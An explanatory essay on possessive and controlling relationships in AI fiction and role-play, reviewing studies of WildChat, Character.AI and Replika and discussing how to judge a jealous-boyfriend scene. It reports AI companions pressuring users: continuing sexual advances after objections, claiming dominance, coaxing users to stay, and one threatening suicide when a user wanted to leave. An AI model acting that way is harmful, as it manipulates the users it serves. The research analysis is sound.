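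## Judging the relationships that users meet in AI fiction and role-play

A pattern that appears only in a model's stories can still affect people, because many users ask for stories. In role-play, users talk directly with the characters, including possessive ones like Martin.

### How much fiction people ask for

The best public evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations that the Allen Institute for AI gathered between April 2023 and May 2024. The institute offered two free chatbots, running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, through the website Hugging Face. Visitors needed no account, but had to agree twice to the collection and release of their conversations. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) used a language model to find the English conversations in which someone asked for fiction. They checked the model on 300 conversations they had labelled by hand.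 It found 94 per cent of the conversations that asked for fiction, and 97 per cent of those it marked as fiction were marked correctly.

Of the 573,453 conversations, 34 per cent involved fiction, defined broadly as anything not grounded in real-world facts, including role-play and "what if" questions. Of the conversations involving fiction, 49 per cent were fan fiction and 27 per cent were sexually explicit.

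These percentages count conversations, not users, and 2 per cent of the users who asked for fiction produced more than 80 per cent of the fiction conversations. One of them started near-identical versions of the same scene thousands of times. When Gupta and colleagues counted only one conversation per user, the share of fiction fell from 34 to 7.1 per cent. The lower figure is a better guide to how common asking for fiction was among users.

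Even that figure may not hold for chatbot users in general. People who find a chatbot on Hugging Face probably know more about technology than most. A free service without a login may also have attracted people who couldn't get ChatGPT in their country, or who wanted to test what the chatbot would write. The sample leaves out conversations in other languages, users of companion apps, and everyone who started after May 2024.

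The prompts were long, with a median of 103 words for the first one, and often specified the characters and plot. One user asked for a pair of evil lovers, each extremely overprotective of the other, and the model wrote them. Experiments with open prompts such as "Write a love story" are therefore weak evidence of what these users read. A model's defaults still matter for whatever a prompt leaves out. In one time-travel story, the user specified the lovers' names, jobs and home towns, and even the purchase of a scarf, then wrote "Add some dialogues", which left how the lovers spoke to each other up to the model.

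### How role-play differs from a finished story

A reader of a novel watches Ruth decide whether to open the door, but in role-play the user can play Ruth and make that decision, while the model writes Martin's responses to what she does. Users can also role-play family relationships. In an example from *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), the user plays a strict parent and the chatbot plays a rebellious child who defies every order.

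Sometimes a third person has also shaped the scene. On Character.AI, a platform with more than 20 million users, people create characters for others to talk to. The creator writes the character's opening line and usually a description, and the model generates the rest. If Martin turns nasty, the cause could be the creator, the model or something the user wrote.

A role-play also has no ending planned by an author, and it stops whenever the user does. If she stops just after Ruth forgives him, there is no later chapter to turn the scene into a warning.

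Each reply becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next one. After ten replies in which Martin is possessive, another possessive reply is the most natural continuation. Consistent with this, *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) found that users were far more likely than chatbots to start harmful exchanges, but that the chatbots matched or exceeded them in later turns.

Small risks also add up over a long conversation. Suppose that each reply has a 5 per cent chance of introducing a new controlling act, independently of the others. Over 40 replies, the chance of at least one is

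$$1 - 0.95^{40} \approx 0.87$$

or 87 per cent. A test that looks at single replies would make this model seem fairly safe, although most users who played for an evening would meet the behaviour.

### Coding jealousy, control and dependence

*Caught in a Mafia Romance*, by Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026), is the largest study of the characters people create. They collected the public descriptions of 5.76 million Character.AI characters and analysed 1,468 of the most popular and 1,000 chosen at random. Two researchers developed the codes used to label the descriptions. A description counted as "unhealthy attachment" if it showed controlling or coercive behaviour, often through words such as "jealous", "obsessive" or "possessive". "Power imbalance" covered unequal money, status or strength, such as between a chief executive and an assistant.

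| Code | Popular characters | Random characters |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate relationship with the user | 63% | 51% |
| Power imbalance | 26% | 16% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |
| Unhealthy attachment | 18% | 9% |

Possessive characters are twice as common in the popular group as in the random one, and the popular group's larger share of intimate relationships doesn't fully explain the difference. Even if every possessive character had an intimate relationship with the user, possessive characters would make up 29 per cent of the intimate characters in the popular group and 18 per cent in the random one.

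The descriptions show what creators wanted, not what the model then wrote, so they are evidence about people's taste in fiction more than about a model's defaults. In one description, a man is abusive and hates the user, but "you suddenly found a way to make him fall in love with you". This is the old romance plot of the hostile hero, with the user as the heroine. Kieserman and colleagues suspect that many such plots come from popular romances, but they did not trace their origins.

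For what chatbots actually write, an older study offers a detailed coding scheme. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024) examined posts and screenshots about Replika, an app that gives each user a single companion, from a Reddit forum between 2017 and 2023. Researchers coded 2,000 of them by hand and GPT-4o coded the rest. They found harmful behaviour by the chatbot in 29.3 per cent of 35,390 items. These are the categories closest to love and jealousy:

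| Category | What counts | Share of harmful cases |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual misconduct | Mainly advances that continue after the user objects | 16.3% |
| Control | Coercion or open claims to dominance over the user | 6.2% |
| Manipulation | Covert pressure, such as showing jealousy to make the user feel guilty | 3.5% |
| Infidelity | Romantic or sexual attachment to someone else | 3% |

In one example of control, a user asks whether to leave work early, and Replika says yes, "because you want to spend more time with me". Control made up 1.8 per cent of all items, harmful or not. Neither figure shows how common these exchanges are in ordinary conversations, because people post the ones that shock or amuse them. The consent category also relies mostly on users objecting explicitly, so it misses those who were uncomfortable and stopped replying. Replika in those years was much weaker than current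 chatbots.

Newer schemes use similar categories. *CompanionSafe* (2026) classifies induced jealousy, withdrawal of affection and loyalty tests as manipulation, and *AICompanionBench* (2026) tests how well language models detect control and manipulation in companion chats. These definitions suit a chatbot that pressures its user. Read literally, they would also flag a character like Martin, even if the user had asked for him to be jealous.

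In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 114 transcripts of Replika or Character.AI chats donated by 110 adults. They left out another 41 that consisted only of story role-play, because a line spoken in character may not express what the user feels. Three to five people coded each included transcript for 14 behaviours related to emotional overreliance, and separately for harm connected with the AI.

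At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63.2 per cent of the transcripts, but in only 9.8 per cent of the users' messages. The first figure is less alarming than it sounds because it includes behaviour that could easily be play. The most widespread behaviour, in 58 transcripts, was treating the AI as a companion with experiences of its own, as when one user asked about its "life as a spy". More specific signs of reliance were rarer. In 16 transcripts, users sought comfort from the AI in a way the coders called dependence. Users were upset after a conflict with it in six, and claimed that only the AI could meet their needs in five. The coders found harm in 10.5 per cent of the transcripts, but the study can't show that reliance caused it.

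Researchers have counted jealousy and distress in these chats, but none of the 14 behaviours concerns how a quarrel ends. They have not counted whether the character apologised, whether the user forgave it, or whether it did the same thing again the next day. Those would be the most useful things to know about the script of the forgiven lover.

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) describes conflicts with AI companions, based on interviews with 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with one between the ages of 18 and 25. Most of them also shared parts of their chats. Companions claimed to need the users' care, coaxed them to keep talking and baited them into arguments. One threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. The researchers recruited partly through online communities and approached people who had posted about their experiences, so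 the study can't show how often companions behave this way.

Chen and Hiniker attribute such behaviour to companies that profit when users stay. A model might produce the same plea even if the company had no commercial motive, because it had learned from romances how a desperate lover talks. Both causes could be at work. Researchers can't separate them by interviewing users, but they could give the same base model a companion's instructions with and without wording that encourages long conversations, then compare how it responds when a user says goodbye.

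### Judging a single exchange

Coding schemes are designed for large collections. To judge one exchange, a reader can work through four questions:

1. What did the user ask for? This includes the character's description and any limits the user set earlier.
2. What did the model add? List each act, feeling or fact that appears first in the model's reply.
3. How does the story frame it? Look at the narration, the other characters' reactions and the consequences so far.
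4. Can the user redirect it? Check what happens when the user's character resists, and when the user gives an instruction outside the story.

Suppose an adult user asks for a tense romantic scene in which she plays Ruth, who comes home late from dinner with a colleague, and the model plays Martin, her jealous boyfriend. In the model's reply, Martin is waiting in the dark kitchen. He takes Ruth's phone, reads her messages and tells her that she won't be seeing this colleague again. "I can't bear the thought of losing you," he says, and the narration adds that Ruth had never felt so loved. The user writes that Ruth holds out her hand for the phone. In the model's next reply, Martin puts it in his pocket, and Ruth laughs and lets him keep it.

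The user asked for jealousy and tension, so the model was not wrong to make Martin jealous. If she had only written "You are my boyfriend Martin", the model would have added the jealousy unprompted. Kieserman and colleagues quote a Reddit user who complained of something similar, a character who proposed marriage after a single compliment.

The model added the phone, the messages and the ban on seeing the colleague. Any of these could belong in a good scene about jealousy, but Martin could also have sulked, or asked an awkward question about the restaurant. One reply doesn't show whether the model tends to make jealous characters controlling, so a researcher would need many replies to the same request.

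The model also added Ruth's feelings and her laugh, which is more serious because the user was playing Ruth. The sentence about feeling loved turns a depiction of control into an endorsement of it, at least for now. Later scenes could show that Ruth was deceiving herself, so the reader should reassess the framing after another ten or twenty replies.

Redirection has to work differently inside and outside the story. Martin may refuse to return the phone when Ruth asks, because a possessive man would be unlikely to give in at once. But the user had Ruth ask for it back, and the model overruled the user by making Ruth give in. If the user now writes in brackets that she wants Ruth to take the phone and leave, the model should write that scene, and Martin shouldn't have the phone again three replies later without explanation. If the user says that she wants to stop playing and "Martin" begs her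 to stay, the pressure is on a real person, and her request for a jealous boyfriend no longer excuses it.

The jealousy is fine, the phone is debatable, and Ruth's laugh is clearly a mistake. A program that searched for controlling behaviour would probably flag the phone but miss the laugh.

### Effects on readers and users

None of the studies described in this section measured whether stories or role-play changed what people believe about love. Research on the content of romances can't show this either. In *Love hurts?*, a 2021 article that Kieserman and colleagues cite, Maas and Bonomi identify abuse in a common trope of popular romantic fiction, but readers may enjoy a possessive hero without wanting to meet one. Wright's theory of scripts also distinguishes knowing a script from applying it.

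A survey might find that keen romance readers are more tolerant of jealousy, but people who already think jealousy proves love may choose such books. A better test would be to assign readers at random to versions of a story in which one character's pursuit of another ends well or badly, and ask about their beliefs some weeks later.

Users describe both worries about role-play and benefits from it. One Reddit user in the Character.AI study feared never finding a partner as perfect as the chatbot. Another replayed situations that had once triggered mental health episodes, and found this an important part of recovery. People who post in such forums are probably more involved than most users, and they can't know how they would have felt without the chatbot.

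There is experimental evidence that a chatbot can change moral judgements, but it doesn't come from fiction. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral certain acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. For four of the cases, participants then talked to a chatbot instructed to shift their ratings, and for another four they talked to one that kept to other subjects. Forty-seven rated the cases again about two weeks later.

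When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 right after the conversation and to 6.81 at the follow-up. In the control conversations, it went from 5.58 to 5.55 and then to 5.38. The chatbot also urged 26 people to be stricter about some cases, and their ratings of those cases rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67.

Teng and colleagues report that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks. The figures for leniency don't support this. Subtracting the change in the control ratings leaves a drop of

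$$0.50 - 0.03 = 0.47 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.67 - 0.20 = 0.47$$

points straight afterwards and two weeks later. An effect that lasts two weeks would still be important, even if it doesn't grow.

A more serious weakness of the design is that the chatbot argued for leniency when a person's first rating was above the midpoint and for strictness when it was below. Unusually high ratings tend to fall when people repeat them, and unusually low ones tend to rise, even if nobody argues with them. The control ratings started near the middle of the scale, so they would show little of this change. The researchers say further analyses ruled out this explanation, but choosing the direction of the argument at random for every case would have been more convincing.

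No participant read a story or played a character. The cases were short descriptions, and the chatbot was instructed to persuade. A love story comes with no such instruction, but readers might resist it less because they don't expect an argument. The same design could test role-play. Participants would rate a man who reads his girlfriend's messages, play Ruth in a scene where this turns out well, badly or not at all, and rate him again two weeks later.

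### Whether models should soften love stories

Some people argue that a model's defaults should avoid rewarding harmful conduct. A user who asks only for a love story hasn't chosen a hero who follows women through the streets. If the model supplies one and gives him a happy ending, the developer made that choice, and the model may repeat it for millions of people. One model's habits can therefore shape a much larger share of stories than one novelist's tastes can. Role-play may strengthen the lesson, because the user's own patience appears to turn Martin into a kind man. On this view, developers needn't wait for proof of harm before changing a default, because users can still ask for something else.

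The opposing view is that fiction must be free to depict harmful conduct, including conduct that goes unpunished. People read about jealousy to understand it, to recognise their own past, or because it is exciting when nobody can get hurt. A filter that can't tell depiction from endorsement will remove stories that warn against abuse along with those that excuse it, making it impossible to write a novel in which Martin breaks Ruth's arm. Softening stories also makes them worse. Models already tend to write much the same tidy love story, and post-training seems to reduce conflict further. One Character.AI user was trying to teach the model that relationships "aren't always just happy and lovey".

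Complaints on Reddit give this side some support. Kieserman and colleagues found that users complained far more often about too little sexual content than about too much. Filters cut off replies mid-scene but let degrading remarks through. The researchers warn that strict limits could drive people to less regulated sites. They also describe users who were distressed by unexpected sexual or coercive scenes, and want protection for minors in particular. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would bar users under 18.

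The two sides disagree less about open prompts than it may seem. A developer can change what a model writes when the user has expressed no preference and still let adults ask for a possessive hero. Under the new default, Martin should sometimes be forgiven, sometimes be shut out, and often not be jealous at all. If he were always punished, or always learned in the last paragraph that trust must be earned, the developer would only have replaced one formula with another.

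The case for a firm rule is strongest when it protects the user's power to stop or redirect a scene. An AI companion that pressures someone who wants to leave does harm whether or not fiction changes anyone's beliefs, and a rule against such pressure doesn't block any story a user has asked for.

The hardest case to judge is an adult who asks for a controlling hero and wants the narration to approve of him. Many published romances do this, and there is little evidence that reading such a scene from a chatbot is more harmful than reading it in a book. Kieserman and colleagues suggest tags and warnings like those on the fan-fiction site Archive of Our Own, and an option to hide characters intended for intimacy. Writers on that site can label a finished story before anyone reads it, but a chatbot writes the scene during the conversation. A platform can therefore label the character in advance,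 but it has to check samples of what the model writes.
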